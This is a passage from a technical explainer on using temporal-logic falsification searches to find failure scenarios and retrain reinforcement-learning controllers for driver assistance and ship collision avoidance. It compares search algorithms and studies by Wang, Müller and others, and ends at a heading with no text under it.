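*Simulated annealing* works on one scenario at a time. It makes a small change and keeps it if the robustness value falls. If the value rises by $\Delta$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that the algorithm gradually lowers. Going from $b=5.5$ to $b=5.2$ raises the value by 4.7, so it would accept this step 62 per cent of the time at $T=10$ but only 1 per cent of the time at $T=1$. The search can therefore escape local minima early on, and later it rarely accepts changes that raise the value much. The temperatures have to suit the scale of the robustness value, and a search that cools too quickly gets stuck in a local minimum.

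*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) resembles the cross-entropy method but adjusts its step size separately, which helps keep the search from narrowing too early. It also learns which parameters should change together, such as how hard the other car brakes and when. *Particle swarm optimization* moves a group of scenarios, pulling each one towards its own best position so far and the group's best. If the group gathers too early around a minimum where the rule still holds, it can miss the scenarios that break it.

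Müller and colleagues compare these three algorithms on their ships. Each search stops at the first counterexample or after 320 simulations, which isn't many for up to 160 parameters. A full covariance matrix for 160 parameters has 12,880 distinct entries, so CMA-ES probably learns little about how the parameters interact before reaching the limit.

*Bayesian optimization* suits simulations that take too much computation to run hundreds of times. It fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of untried scenarios and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates a scenario that looks either dangerous or informative. Kötz and colleagues point out that the approach scales poorly with the number of input parameters.

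Path-planning methods build a scenario piece by piece. A *rapidly exploring random tree* starts from an initial state and adds branches by trying different inputs from states it has already reached, until a branch reaches a failure. According to Müller and colleagues, such methods tend to do well in high-dimensional state spaces but worse when failures occupy a tiny part of the space, and they need access to the system's current state. ForeSee uses another kind of tree search, Monte Carlo tree search, to explore the formula's syntax tree. Multiple-shooting methods simulate short segments from many different states. Once a segment reaches an unsafe state, they refine the starting points until the segments join into one complete trajectory.

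### Learning to falsify

A second learned policy can also run the search. Akazaki and colleagues trained one to choose each input after seeing how the system responded to the previous one. The other optimizers fix the whole input sequence before the simulation starts and can revise it only for the next run.

The reward comes from the formula. For a rule "always $\varphi$", each step earns

$$r_t=e^{-\rho(\varphi,t)}-1$$

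The reward at each step grows exponentially as the robustness value falls. A robustness value of 3 gives a reward of about −0.95, a value of zero gives no reward, and a value of −1 gives about 1.7. The lowest values therefore dominate the sum, so maximising the total reward approximates minimising the smallest robustness value over time. Rules about the future need rewriting first, so that each step's reward depends only on what has already happened.

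Akazaki and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A3C and DDQN, on a simulated automatic transmission with throttle and brake as inputs. Each algorithm had 20 attempts per rule and up to 200 simulations per attempt. The table gives the success rate for three of the nine rules, with the median number of simulations in brackets. A failed attempt counts as 200 simulations.

| Rule | A3C | DDQN | Simulated annealing | Cross-entropy |
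|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below a limit | 100% (16.5) | 100% (24.5) | 65% (118.5) | 10% (200) |
| Vehicle speed stays below a limit | 65% (125) | 100% (63) | 0% (200) | 0% (200) |
| After a shift into first gear, the gear stays engaged for a second | 75% (67.5) | 10% (200) | 20% (200) | 85% (26.5) |

The learned falsifiers did much better on the speed rules, but the cross-entropy method did best on the gear rule. Gears change in whole steps, so the robustness value probably gave little indication of whether the learned falsifiers were getting closer to breaking that rule. These preliminary results from 2018 use the best interval length for each algorithm, which someone with a new system wouldn't know in advance. With one-second intervals, the learned falsifiers hadn't finished after five days on three of the rules.

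Müller and colleagues consider learned falsifiers well suited to long scenarios, because the falsifier's policy doesn't grow with the scenario's length. But training a falsifier is tedious and has to start again for each system. In adversarial training, the system under test changes whenever the controller learns, which brings back much of the difficulty of training two policies together.

### Searching a cheaper copy of the system

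Several recent methods reduce the number of simulations needed by learning a *surrogate*, a model that imitates the system and takes less computation to run. Kundu and colleagues compare two kinds. Their first tool, DTFal, simulates random scenarios and fits a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the scenario's parameters. It finds the branch with a negative prediction, or the one closest to zero if there is none, and simulates random scenarios that meet that branch's conditions. If too few of them are counterexamples, it adds the results to its data and refits the tree.

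On the four braking runs above, a fully grown tree would put 5.8 in its own branch, with the condition $b>5.65$. If the car ahead can brake at up to 10 m/s², the next scenarios would come from anywhere between 5.65 and 10, and 92 per cent of that range leads to a crash. The tree does well here because danger keeps increasing with $b$. If only a narrow band of values were dangerous, most of the new scenarios could miss it.

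The other tool, NNFal, trains a neural network to predict the system's state from the initial conditions, the inputs and the time. It then attacks the network with algorithms designed to make neural networks fail, and checks each result on the real system. If the violation occurs only in the network, the tool excludes that scenario and tries again.

Out of 37 combinations of system and rule, DTFal found counterexamples for 33 and NNFal for 14. This is partly because NNFal handles only rules about avoiding a region of states, so it could not attempt 13 of the 37. It failed on ten of the other 24. Training the networks took up to 4.3 hours per system. Kundu and colleagues left this out of NNFal's search times because the same network can be used for several rules, but they did count the time for training the trees. In one case, a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, none of 2,000 random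 simulations produced a violation, but DTFal found one in all ten attempts, in about 1.5 seconds each.

Kötz and colleagues go further and learn the equations of motion. They train a neural network on recorded trajectories, convert it into an explicit formula, and compute the input that should violate the rule most strongly. They test each candidate on the real system, and if it doesn't break the rule, they add the run to the training data. They allowed ten runs per attempt. On a magnet levitating above a coil, the method broke two rules within four runs every time, and a harder rule in 6 of 10 attempts, with 4.8 runs on average. These are very few runs, but they tested only one system, which they picked partly because it doesn't switch between modes of operation.

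### How the tools compare

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, has a category for falsification tools. Participants report how many of ten attempts succeeded on each rule and how many simulations they needed on average. Kundu and colleagues reproduce the 2024 results and add their own.

One benchmark system is a line of five cars, with a rule that the gap between two of them never exceeds 40. Every tool with a reported result broke this rule in all ten attempts, but the average number of simulations ranged from 3 for a tool called FReaK to 396 for another, FalCAuN, with DTFal at 170. For a harder rule about the same gap, with three nested time operators, only FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts, and it took about 1,350 simulations on average. DTFal never broke that rule, but it did break a rule for an engine's fuel controller that no competition entry broke, and one about an aircraft's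 collision avoidance that only one entry broke.

No tool does best on every problem, and the competition's measure doesn't quite match what matters for training, because it counts simulations of a system that stays the same. A surrogate of the whole black box imitates one particular policy and goes out of date when that policy improves, so the effort of building it helps for only a short time. Wang and colleagues simulate two points moving along a straight lane, which takes little compute, so they can use a simple search that starts afresh. Training also benefits from many different counterexamples, whereas the competition requires only one. DTFal has an advantage here because, in most cases, it took little longer to find more than 50 than to find one.

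All of these searches can miss a violation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification as effective at finding bugs but without guarantees.

### Crashes that no policy could avoid

The allowed set should contain only scenarios in which some policy could keep to the rule. An unrestricted search can put a stationary car one metre in front of ours while we are driving at 30 m/s. The robustness value will be very low, but every possible policy would crash, so we learn nothing about this one. The scenario is also useless for training, because PPO learns from differences between actions, and here they all lead to the same crash.

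Wang and colleagues ensure this by starting the car ahead at least a *safe distance* away. They assume that both cars can brake at up to $a_{\max}=10$ m/s² and that the following car reacts after a delay $\delta$ of 0.3 s. If the following car drives at $v_f$ and the leading car at $v_l$, the distance is

$$s_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,\delta$$

The fraction is the difference between the two braking distances, and the last term is the distance our car covers before it reacts. In the braking example both speeds are 30 m/s, so the fraction is zero and the safe distance is $30\cdot 0.3=9$ m. The cars start 30 m apart, so the crash at $b=6.1$ is avoidable. A policy that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 10 m/s² stops after $9+45=54$ m, about 50 m behind the car ahead. If the car ahead brakes at the full 10 m/s², the gap is still 21 m.

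The sluggish policy in the example needs a gap of 60 m to avoid a crash in the same emergency. At this speed, any starting gap from 9 m to 60 m therefore allows a crash that is the policy's own fault, and these are the scenarios worth training on. The guarantee depends on how hard the car ahead is allowed to brake as well as on the starting gap. If it could brake at 15 m/s², it would stop after 30 m, and a gap of 9 m would no longer be enough.

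### Other ships have rules too

At sea, a starting distance isn't enough, because whether our vessel can comply also depends on what the other vessel does later. The international collision regulations (COLREGs) assign duties to both vessels in an encounter. A *give-way* vessel must change course noticeably, and a *stand-on* vessel must keep its course and speed. An adversary free to ignore its duties could turn towards our vessel every time our vessel tried to get out of the way, and the resulting violation would be the adversary's fault.

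Müller and colleagues therefore require the adversary to obey its own specification. They focus on rules that require our vessel to give way. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the adversary is the stand-on vessel, so the simulator overrides the search's inputs, sets the adversary's acceleration to zero and steadies its course. In a head-on encounter, both vessels must give way, so the adversary turns about 20 degrees to starboard within 75 seconds, holds that course for 75 seconds and returns to its original course in another 75. The search can still choose how the vessels approach each other.

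Müller and colleagues make the search produce an encounter first by adding a large constant $M$ to the input robustness of any scenario without one. If $M$ were 1,000, a scenario with no encounter and an input robustness of 6 would score 1,006, while an encounter with an output robustness of 15 would score 15. Lower scores rank first, so any encounter ranks ahead of any scenario without one, even if the policy handles the encounter well.

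Our vessel must also turn by 20 degrees within 75 seconds after the encounter first counts as persistent. From a straight course, this takes about 53 seconds at the highest angular acceleration in the simulation, so the turn is physically possible. The rule also requires our vessel to remove the risk of collision in time, and being able to make the turn doesn't prove that it can always do so.

With more than one adversary, a scenario can be unfair even if every adversary obeys the rules. If one vessel is overtaking ours while another crosses our path, our vessel must keep its course and speed for the first and change course for the second. It then breaks a rule whatever it does, although both adversaries behave correctly. Müller and colleagues limit their study to two vessels for this reason. Larger encounters would first need formal rules that all the vessels can satisfy together, and proving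 that such rules exist is difficult even with simplified ship dynamics.

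## How do the scenarios found enter the training of the policy?

A counterexample shows that the policy fails, for example by crashing when the car ahead brakes, but not what it should have done instead. The simulator therefore runs the scenario again as a training episode, and PPO uses the rewards to determine which actions to make more likely. The driving and maritime studies both do this, but they differ in when the searches start and how long a scenario stays in use.

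### The driving algorithm step by step

FRARL, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, is an ordinary PPO loop with a search added at the end:

1. Several copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. PPO estimates the advantage of each action and updates the network.
3. If the total number of steps is still below a threshold $t_f$, the loop returns to step 1.
4. Otherwise the algorithm freezes the policy and resets the search's probability distribution to its starting values.
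5. For $n_f$ rounds, the search tests scenarios on the frozen policy and refits the distribution.
6. The simulator loads the scenarios found, and the loop returns to step 1.

In the experiments $t_f$ is 200,000 steps. At 25 steps a second this is about two hours and 13 minutes of simulated driving, or at least 400 episodes. During this warm-up the car ahead follows accelerations from the HighD recordings and starts at a random distance, between the safe distance and 40 metres beyond it.

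After the warm-up, Wang and colleagues search for scenarios after every tenth PPO iteration, although their pseudocode searches after every iteration. Each search uses S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox for falsifying temporal-logic specifications, and returns ten scenarios. The simulator picks among these at random until the next search.

RARL, as Pinto and colleagues proposed it, also trains one side while the other stays fixed. Wang and colleagues do the same in their RARL comparison, training the policy for ten iterations and then the adversary for one. But a learned adversary keeps its weights from one turn to the next and can respond to the policy during an episode. FRARL's search starts from scratch every time and produces a fixed sequence of accelerations, so the car ahead brakes the same way even if the policy learns to brake earlier.

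It is not entirely clear when training should end. Wang and colleagues write that the procedure repeats until the policy converges to zero violations, but the loop in their pseudocode stops after a set number of steps. They also don't explain what the simulator trains on if S-TaLiRo finds fewer than ten counterexamples, which should happen more often as the policy improves.

### Why the adversary has to wait

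Wang and colleagues introduced the warm-up because their policies converged more slowly when the adversary interfered too early. They give no figures for this, but they cite *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which a policy that faced a learned adversary from the start could not attain any rewards. That method therefore lets the policy act alone for an initial period. Afterwards the policy and the adversary take turns within the episode, each acting for a certain number of steps.

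A likely reason is that PPO learns from differences between outcomes. Take the earlier example of a policy that reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s², with both cars starting at 30 m/s and 30 m apart. If the car ahead brakes at 6.1 m/s², our car is about 1.2 m short of the road it needs. Now suppose that the training-time randomness adds independent noise to each command, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². Over the six seconds until the car stops, this changes the stopping distance with a standard deviation of

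$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \cdot 6^3}{3}} \approx 1.7 \text{ m}$$

where 0.04 s is the length of a time step. About 23 per cent of the training episodes then avoid the crash by luck, and PPO can make the commands in those episodes likelier.

If the car ahead brakes at the full 10 m/s², the same policy is 30 m short. A better policy could still avoid the crash, but adding noise of this size to the current one will almost never do so. Every episode then ends in a collision, and PPO learns little except that a later crash is penalized slightly less after discounting. An untrained policy has this problem in most emergencies. After a warm-up, it keeps its distance and brakes when the gap closes, so some of its random variations succeed.

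However, the warm-up can't be the whole of training. Reddi and colleagues point out that training against a purely random adversary reduces the policy's problem to ordinary reward maximisation but produces a less robust policy. The same probably holds for recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues do not compare warm-up lengths, so 200,000 steps may be more or less than the policy needs.

### Random in training, deterministic in the search

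The example also shows why Wang and colleagues keep the policy random during training. PPO can learn that a different command works better only if the policy sometimes tries one. During the search, they switch the randomness off so that runs are repeatable.

As a result, the controller used in training differs slightly from the one the search tested. In the scenario with braking at 6.1 m/s², the deterministic policy always crashes, but only about 77 per cent of the random training episodes end in a crash. This mismatch is useful near the boundary between crashing and stopping in time. Well past the boundary, both versions of the policy crash every time.

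A search's stopping rule could therefore affect how much the policy learns from its results. The cross-entropy method runs until its distribution settles, so it tends towards the worst crashes, in this example towards 10 m/s² rather than 6.1 m/s². The maritime searches stop at the first counterexample, which may be mild. Neither study tested whether mild or severe violations make better training material.

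### The maritime algorithm and its pool

Müller and colleagues have no warm-up. Their algorithm starts with an empty scenario pool and runs its first searches against an untrained policy. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw a goal for our vessel and initial states for both vessels at random, from ranges chosen to make a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter likely.
2. Search for accelerations of the other vessel that make the current policy break the rule. Stop at the first counterexample or after 320 simulations.
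3. Store the initial states, the goal and the accelerations in the pool. If the pool already holds 1,024 scenarios, discard the oldest.
4. Repeat this until there are 16 new scenarios.
5. Train the policy with PPO on episodes drawn from the pool.

The pool stores scenarios, not trajectories. When a scenario is drawn for training, the current policy runs it from the start and may act quite differently from the policy that failed it during the search. Reusing the old trajectories would not suit PPO, which learns from the current policy's own actions.

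A scenario enters the pool even if its search has used all 320 simulations without finding a violation. Some scenarios in the pool are therefore near misses, and others contain no encounter. An advantage is that the pool always receives 16 new scenarios, however good the policy becomes. The share of actual violations in the pool should shrink as training succeeds.

The ships can do without the warm-up that the cars needed, possibly because their policy is rewarded differently. The braking assistant's reward consists only of penalties for crashing and reversing, so a policy that always crashes has almost nothing to learn from. The maritime policy earns reward at every step for getting closer to its goal and loses some for turning or for sailing at an unusual speed, so it can learn basic steering even in episodes where it breaks the traffic rule. Müller and colleagues did not test a version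 with a warm-up, so leaving it out may still have slowed learning.

| | Wang and colleagues (cars) | Müller and colleagues (ships) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 200,000 steps with recorded traffic | None |
| Initial conditions | Chosen by the search | Drawn at random and then fixed |
| New scenarios | 10 after every 10 PPO iterations | 16 per iteration |
| Pool | The 10 from the latest search | The latest 1,024 |
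| Search budget | $n_f$ rounds, value not given | 320 simulations per scenario |
| Stopping rule for training | Zero violations in the text, a fixed number of steps in the pseudocode | 20 million steps |

The choice of initial conditions affects how varied the training is. FRARL's search can place the car ahead at the most dangerous starting position allowed. If the search's distribution has narrowed by the end, the ten scenarios drawn from it may be nearly identical. The 16 maritime searches start from 16 random situations, so their results differ even if every search produces the same strategy for the other vessel. But some of those situations may be harmless whatever the other vessel does, and a search that starts from one of those is wasted.

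### What the searches cost

With 16 scenarios and up to 320 simulations for each, a maritime iteration can take

$$16 \times 320 = 5{,}120$$

simulations before PPO trains on any of the new scenarios. Each simulation has up to 80 time steps, which makes 409,600 steps in total. The search uses them only to compute robustness values, and PPO learns nothing from them directly. Since the whole training run consists of 20 million steps, 49 iterations at the full budget would already simulate as many steps as all of the training.

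The number of simulations each search needs depends on how good the policy is. An untrained policy breaks the rule easily, so most searches should end after a few simulations. A good policy follows the rule in most simulations, so more searches run to the limit. The search therefore takes the most computation late in training, when it finds the fewest violations.

The first version of the maritime study, from 2025, used smaller numbers. It searched for six scenarios after every 5,000 training steps, with at most 100 simulations per scenario. Over 5 million training steps, that is 1,000 rounds of searching and up to 600,000 simulations. At 100 time steps per simulation, the searches could total 60 million steps, twelve times as many as the training itself.

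The number of simulated steps is an imperfect measure of computing time, because all candidates in one batch of a search can run in parallel and the search requires no neural network updates. Each new batch, however, has to wait for the results of the previous one. Müller and colleagues expect the effort to grow with the number of other vessels, although more vessels would probably also lead to fewer scenarios without an encounter.

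Searching less often saves computation, but the policy then trains longer on scenarios aimed at an older version of itself. Wang and colleagues chose ten iterations between searches and did not report results for other intervals.

### The reward stays and the scenarios move

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the scenarios come from a fixed distribution $D$, such as the recorded traffic, and training looks for a policy that earns a high expected reward on them. The falsification loop leaves the reward alone and changes $D$. If $\pi_k$ is the policy at the $k$-th search and the simulator uses only the latest results, then

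$$D_k = \mathrm{search}(\pi_k, \varphi), \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \mathrm{PPO}\big(\pi_k, D_k\big)$$

With a pool, $D_k$ also contains the results of earlier searches. In both cases, PPO keeps $D_k$ fixed while it updates the policy. The update doesn't account for the fact that the next search will find different scenarios because the policy has changed.

The search uses the specification $\varphi$ only to find scenarios, so the policy can learn the rule only if its reward also depends on it. If the braking assistant received no penalty for reversing, PPO would have no reward signal to correct that behaviour, however many scenarios S-TaLiRo found in which the assistant reverses. Both studies include the rule in the policy's reward. The maritime reward adds a fixed amount when the vessel handles an encounter correctly, subtracts the same amount when it doesn't, and adds nothing if there is no encounter.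 This reward uses only the sign of the output robustness, while the search also uses its size.

Moving the distribution also disturbs PPO's advantage estimates. Wang and colleagues' network has a second output, the *value* $V(s)$, which predicts the future reward from state $s$. The estimate of the advantage starts from the prediction error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

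and adds up the errors from that step onwards, with later ones counting for less. The state doesn't include what the car ahead is about to do. $V(s)$ is therefore an average over the scenarios in which that state occurs, and it becomes wrong when the scenarios change.

Suppose that 5 per cent of ordinary episodes passing through a certain state end in a crash. Without discounting, the value of that state is −0.05. The simulator then loads the results of a search, and half the episodes passing through the state now end in a crash. The correct value is now −0.5, but the network at first still predicts −0.05. If the advantage is simply the outcome minus the prediction, a crash gets an advantage of −0.95 and an escape gets 0.05, instead of −0.5 and 0.5. Until the value estimate adjusts, PPO mostly discourages the actions that led to crashes and hardly reinforces the ones that prevented them.

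In the same example, the average training reward drops from −0.05 to −0.5 although the policy hasn't changed. A falling reward during training can therefore mean that the search has found harder scenarios. Wang and colleagues measure progress on separate recorded and random scenarios because a policy is bound to get low rewards in scenarios built to defeat it.

Neither study proves that the loop converges. For RARL, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that jointly optimising the two policies is hard even in principle, because the problem is generally non-convex for one side and non-concave for the other. When the adversary is a search, each change to the policy can still create a new weakness. The next search may find that weakness, but training on it may bring back an earlier one.

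### How long to keep a scenario

A neural network that trains on new data often gets worse at what it learned earlier (*catastrophic forgetting*). FRARL seems vulnerable to this because the new scenarios replace the previous environment in the pseudocode, and Wang and colleagues don't mention keeping old counterexamples or continuing to train on recorded traffic. A policy that has learned to handle sudden braking from high speed could lose this ability while it trains on ten scenarios with slow traffic. The next search might find the weakness again, but only if it tries a similar scenario.

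With only ten scenarios, the policy may also overfit. Wang and colleagues wanted each HighD recording to appear at most once in training to avoid overfitting, yet the simulator draws on the same ten search results for ten iterations.

The maritime pool keeps scenarios for longer. At 16 new scenarios per iteration, each scenario stays for 64 iterations before newer ones replace it, so the policy keeps practising encounters that defeated earlier versions of it. In the first version of the study, the pool held 100 scenarios. If the simulator drew them with equal probability, each appeared in at least eight episodes on average before it was discarded.

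Keeping scenarios for a long time makes the pool slower to reflect the policy's current weaknesses. Once the pool is full, only 16 of its 1,024 scenarios come from the latest searches. If the policy has learned to handle all the others, about one episode in 64 contains a situation that it still gets wrong. An old scenario can also become vacuous, because the other vessel's accelerations were chosen to produce an encounter with a policy that held its course for a certain time. A policy that now turns earlier may never enter that encounter.

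One could remove such scenarios by simulating the whole pool again with the current policy. This would take 1,024 simulations, a fifth of the maximum search budget for one iteration. The algorithm could then draw more often from the scenarios that still cause violations and keep a few of the others as practice. Neither study tried this, and Müller and colleagues did not report how pool size affects the result.

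Mixing in ordinary scenarios would address a different kind of forgetting. With a share $\alpha$ of scenarios from the search and the rest from normal traffic, the training distribution would be

$$D = \alpha\, D_{\text{search}} + (1-\alpha)\, D_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The maritime algorithm uses $\alpha = 1$ throughout, and FRARL's pseudocode switches from 0 to 1 after the warm-up. At $\alpha = 1$, emergencies become routine for the policy instead of rare, and nothing in PPO's objective preserves performance in quiet traffic except where the same behaviour works in both.

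Some evidence suggests that this matters. In ordinary test scenarios, Müller and colleagues found that the policies trained with falsification reached their goal about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a baseline trained on new random scenarios in every episode. Part of the difference may come from obeying the rules, since a vessel that gives way takes a longer route. Training the same policy with several values of $\alpha$ would help separate the two effects, but neither study did so.

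## Does the method make driving controllers safer?

Wang and colleagues presented the first test of FRARL at an IEEE machine-learning conference in 2020. They compared it with RARL and with PPO alone on two driver-assistance systems. One of them, a braking assistant, crashed in 4.59 per cent of highway test scenarios after training with PPO alone and in 0.015 per cent after training with falsification. A difference this large is hard to dismiss, but the experiment's design makes it difficult to tell how much of it is due to falsification.

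### Two controllers on one lane

Both systems control only the acceleration of a car following one other car on a straight 600-metre lane. They share the specification that the car must never collide or reverse.

Both lose 1 for crashing or reversing, which is the braking assistant's whole reward. The second system, an adaptive cruise control, also has to follow the other car at a sensible distance and speed, so it has two smaller penalties, which apply at every time step:

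- $0.1\,e^{-5s/s_{\text{safe}}}$ if the gap $s$ is shorter than the safe distance $s_{\text{safe}}$;
- $0.05\,e^{-5v/v_l}$ if the gap is longer than that but our speed $v$ is below the other car's speed $v_l$.

The first penalty is about 0.008 per step at half the safe distance and approaches 0.1 just before contact. The second is about 0.004 at half the other car's speed. Wang and colleagues picked the coefficients by grid search and found that the exponential form improved the policy considerably. So they tuned the policy's reward by hand, but not the adversary's.

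### Recorded traffic and three kinds of training

Wang and colleagues built 20-second scenarios from the shorter HighD recordings. They removed the cars that changed lanes, which left 97,184 recordings, and kept those of at least ten seconds. They then cut each acceleration signal to ten seconds and appended a time-reversed copy. This produced 93,454 signals, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing.

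Accelerations keep their sign when played backwards, so a driver who slowed from 30 to 25 m/s in the ten recorded seconds slows to 20 m/s in the next ten. The test traffic is realistic from moment to moment, but half of it is artificial and its overall changes in speed are twice those in the recordings.

For each system, the researchers trained ten policies with PPO alone, ten with RARL and ten with FRARL, using a different random seed each time. All 60 policies had the same warm-up without an adversary. After that, the car ahead kept following recordings for the PPO policies, while an adversary controlled it for the RARL and FRARL policies.

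Each trained policy then drove through 28,037 recorded scenarios that were not used in training. It also drove through 28,037 scenarios in which the acceleration of the car ahead was random within a fixed range. The table gives the average rate of each violation, with the corresponding number of scenarios per policy in brackets.

| System and test | Violation | PPO | RARL | FRARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
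| Braking assistant, HighD | Collision | 4.59% (1,287) | 2.70% (757) | 0.015% (4.2) |
| | Reversing | 0.34% (95) | 0.009% (2.5) | 0 |
| Braking assistant, random | Collision | 6.05% (1,696) | 3.59% (1,007) | 0.025% (7.0) |
| | Reversing | 0.40% (112) | 0.026% (7.3) | 0.0018% (0.5) |
| Cruise control, HighD | Collision | 0.24% (67) | 0.17% (48) | 0 |
| | Reversing | 0.005% (1.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise control, random | Collision | 0.33% (93) | 0.26% (73) | 0 |
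| | Reversing | 0.028% (7.9) | 0.013% (3.6) | 0 |

On recorded traffic, braking assistants trained with FRARL collided about 1/300 as often as those trained with PPO and about 1/180 as often as those trained with RARL. The ten FRARL policies together crashed about 42 times in 280,370 runs. The cruise controllers trained with FRARL never crashed or reversed in either test, although this doesn't prove that they can't.

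A collision rate of 4.59 per cent, averaged over ten policies, could come from ten policies that each crash at about that rate, or from one that crashes in 46 per cent of scenarios and nine that never crash. In the second case, FRARL would mainly prevent failed training runs, as the adversary seemed to do for the hopper in Pinto and colleagues' experiments. That would still be useful, but less so to an engineer who can train ten policies and keep the best. Wang and colleagues report that results varied less between FRARL policies during training, but they don't give each policy's final collision rate.

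During training, the car also spent far fewer time steps closer than the safe distance with FRARL on both systems, and the episode reward was slightly higher. FRARL's braking assistant reached an average reward of zero, the best possible, about halfway through training.

Wang and colleagues observe that FRARL's advantage was greater in random scenarios than in recorded ones, and take this as a sign that it helps policies generalise. For the braking assistant's collisions, the advantage on random traffic was larger in percentage points (6.0, compared with 4.6 on recorded traffic) but smaller as a ratio (a 242-fold reduction, compared with 306-fold). I wouldn't conclude much from either comparison.

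### A better reward did much of the same work

The table also shows a difference that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. Without an adversary, the cruise control crashed in 0.24 per cent of recorded scenarios and the braking assistant in 4.59 per cent. Both used the same algorithm, network and traffic, so the reward probably explains the 19-fold difference. The cruise control's reward falls slightly whenever the car gets too close, while the braking assistant's reward is unaffected by a near miss.

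This suggests that part of FRARL's success with the braking assistant came from supplying the crashes this policy needs in order to learn. Falsification still did better than the denser reward (0.015 against 0.24 per cent), and combining the two did best.

Perhaps training on any large set of emergencies would have worked nearly as well. The 2020 experiment lacks an obvious control, a fourth group of policies trained on random hard braking with no search and no specification.

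### Why did the search beat the learned adversary?

According to Wang and colleagues, a learned adversary looks for scenarios in which the policy's reward stays low, but these may not be dangerous. Once the policy behaves well, this adversary does little to make it safer. Temporal-logic falsification instead keeps searching until it finds a safety-critical scenario.

In the cruise-control task, if the car ahead speeds away and our car stays at half its speed for 400 steps, the small penalties add up to about 1.6. Ignoring discounting, that is more than the penalty for a crash, so an adversary whose reward is the controller's total penalty may do better by driving away than by causing a collision.

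A difference between the adversaries' goals doesn't explain FRARL's lead over RARL on the braking assistant, where the lead is much larger. The braking policy loses reward only for crashing or reversing, the same two events that the specification forbids. A low-reward scenario is therefore always a violation, so the RARL adversary and the falsification search had the same goal.

The RARL adversary and the falsification search received different information, though. The adversary's reward was 1 when a violation occurred and 0 until then, so it learned as little from a near miss as from a run in which the cars stayed far apart. The search used the robustness value, which falls as the gap between the cars closes. As the policy improved and crashes became rare, the adversary had less to learn from, but the search could still rank near misses. I find this a more convincing explanation for the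 braking assistant result, but nobody has tested it by giving the RARL adversary a reward based on distance.

### An uneven contest

The search also had more control over the scenario than the RARL adversary, because it chose where the car ahead started. The RARL adversary presumably got a random starting position, since the only other method Wang and colleagues describe is the random start used in the warm-up. Only one random start in eight is within five metres of the safe distance, but the search could choose such a start every time.

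The methods may also have used different amounts of computation, since Wang and colleagues don't report how many simulations the search used. If the training curves count only the steps that PPO learned from, reaching zero reward in half the training steps is weak evidence about the total computation. Wang and colleagues chose the ten-to-one training ratio between policy and RARL adversary empirically.

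All three methods used the default settings of OpenAI Baselines, a public library of reinforcement-learning code, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, so tuning did not favour the new method. However, defaults meant for training one policy may work badly for a pair of competing policies, and RARL is known to be unstable. A braking assistant that crashes in one in 22 ordinary highway scenarios is also a weak baseline, because in this simulator a few lines of code that brake fully whenever the gap shrinks to the safe distance should avoid every collision.

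We learn little about temporal logic itself from the experiment, because the formula involves no order of events and no deadline. A search that minimised the smallest gap and the lowest speed of each run would have had practically the same objective. The tests leave out the rule against overtaking on the right, which motivated the use of temporal logic. Wang and colleagues left such traffic rules to future work, and Müller and colleagues say their maritime study differs from this one in its more complex specifications.

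The FRARL researchers did not run a falsification search against the finished policies, because low reward is inevitable in the scenarios it finds. That is a good reason not to use those scenarios to plot training progress, but it is less persuasive for the final comparison, where every policy could be given the same search budget and the successful searches counted. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test by training a fresh adversary against each frozen policy. Without such a test, we know that FRARL policies rarely fail in traffic that was not designed to be difficult, but we don't know how easily someone could still make them fail.

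### Later studies of training on failures

No published study seems to have replicated the results in the 2020 tables. The closest later driving study is *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022). It also uses a black-box search to find scenarios where a reinforcement-learning driver fails, then continues training the existing policy to fix those failures. It reports significantly fewer failures and collisions in simulation. As in FRARL, the policy could not steer.

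In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) used a two-lane highway on which cars can change lanes. Their adversary is a learned policy that drives the other car. Its hand-weighted reward is for collisions and for approaching the controller's car lengthwise and sideways. The adversary caused collisions in more than 90 per cent of runs against both a rule-based and a learned controller. Retraining the learned controller against it reduced collisions by 26 per cent, a result Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl call preliminary.

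That is a far smaller gain than FRARL's, but the two figures measure different things. Kulkarni and colleagues' adversary could start behind our car and was rewarded for any collision, so some of these crashes may have been unavoidable. FRARL's adversary was always in front and never started closer than the safe distance. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested their controllers against adversaries, while Wang and colleagues tested theirs in ordinary and random traffic.

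Other projects train on dangerous scenarios without a temporal-logic search. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects the adversary's behaviour by its similarity to real crashes. Driving policies trained this way succeeded 9.2 per cent more often on average across seven test settings. *AccidentSim* (2025) generates collisions from accident reports. A reinforcement-learning driver trained on these collisions had a collision rate of 0.073, compared with 0.112 for the next best source of scenarios.

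These results make it plausible that training on dangerous scenarios generally helps. FRARL makes the stronger claim that it pays to search for scenarios that defeat the *current* policy. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) offers some evidence on this. It trained two planners, which turn camera images into a path for the car, on several kinds of generated scenes and measured how often they then crashed:

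| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Written as rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial, but aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Aimed at the planner in training | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Scenes aimed at the planner helped most for both controllers. Rule-based scenes alone produced almost two thirds of the improvement for SparseDrive but only about a sixth for DiffusionDrive, so how much a search adds over a list of standard emergencies seems to depend on the controller. The scenes aimed at no planner were also at a disadvantage because their example path showed a car that didn't react to the danger.

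### Safer, or only slower?

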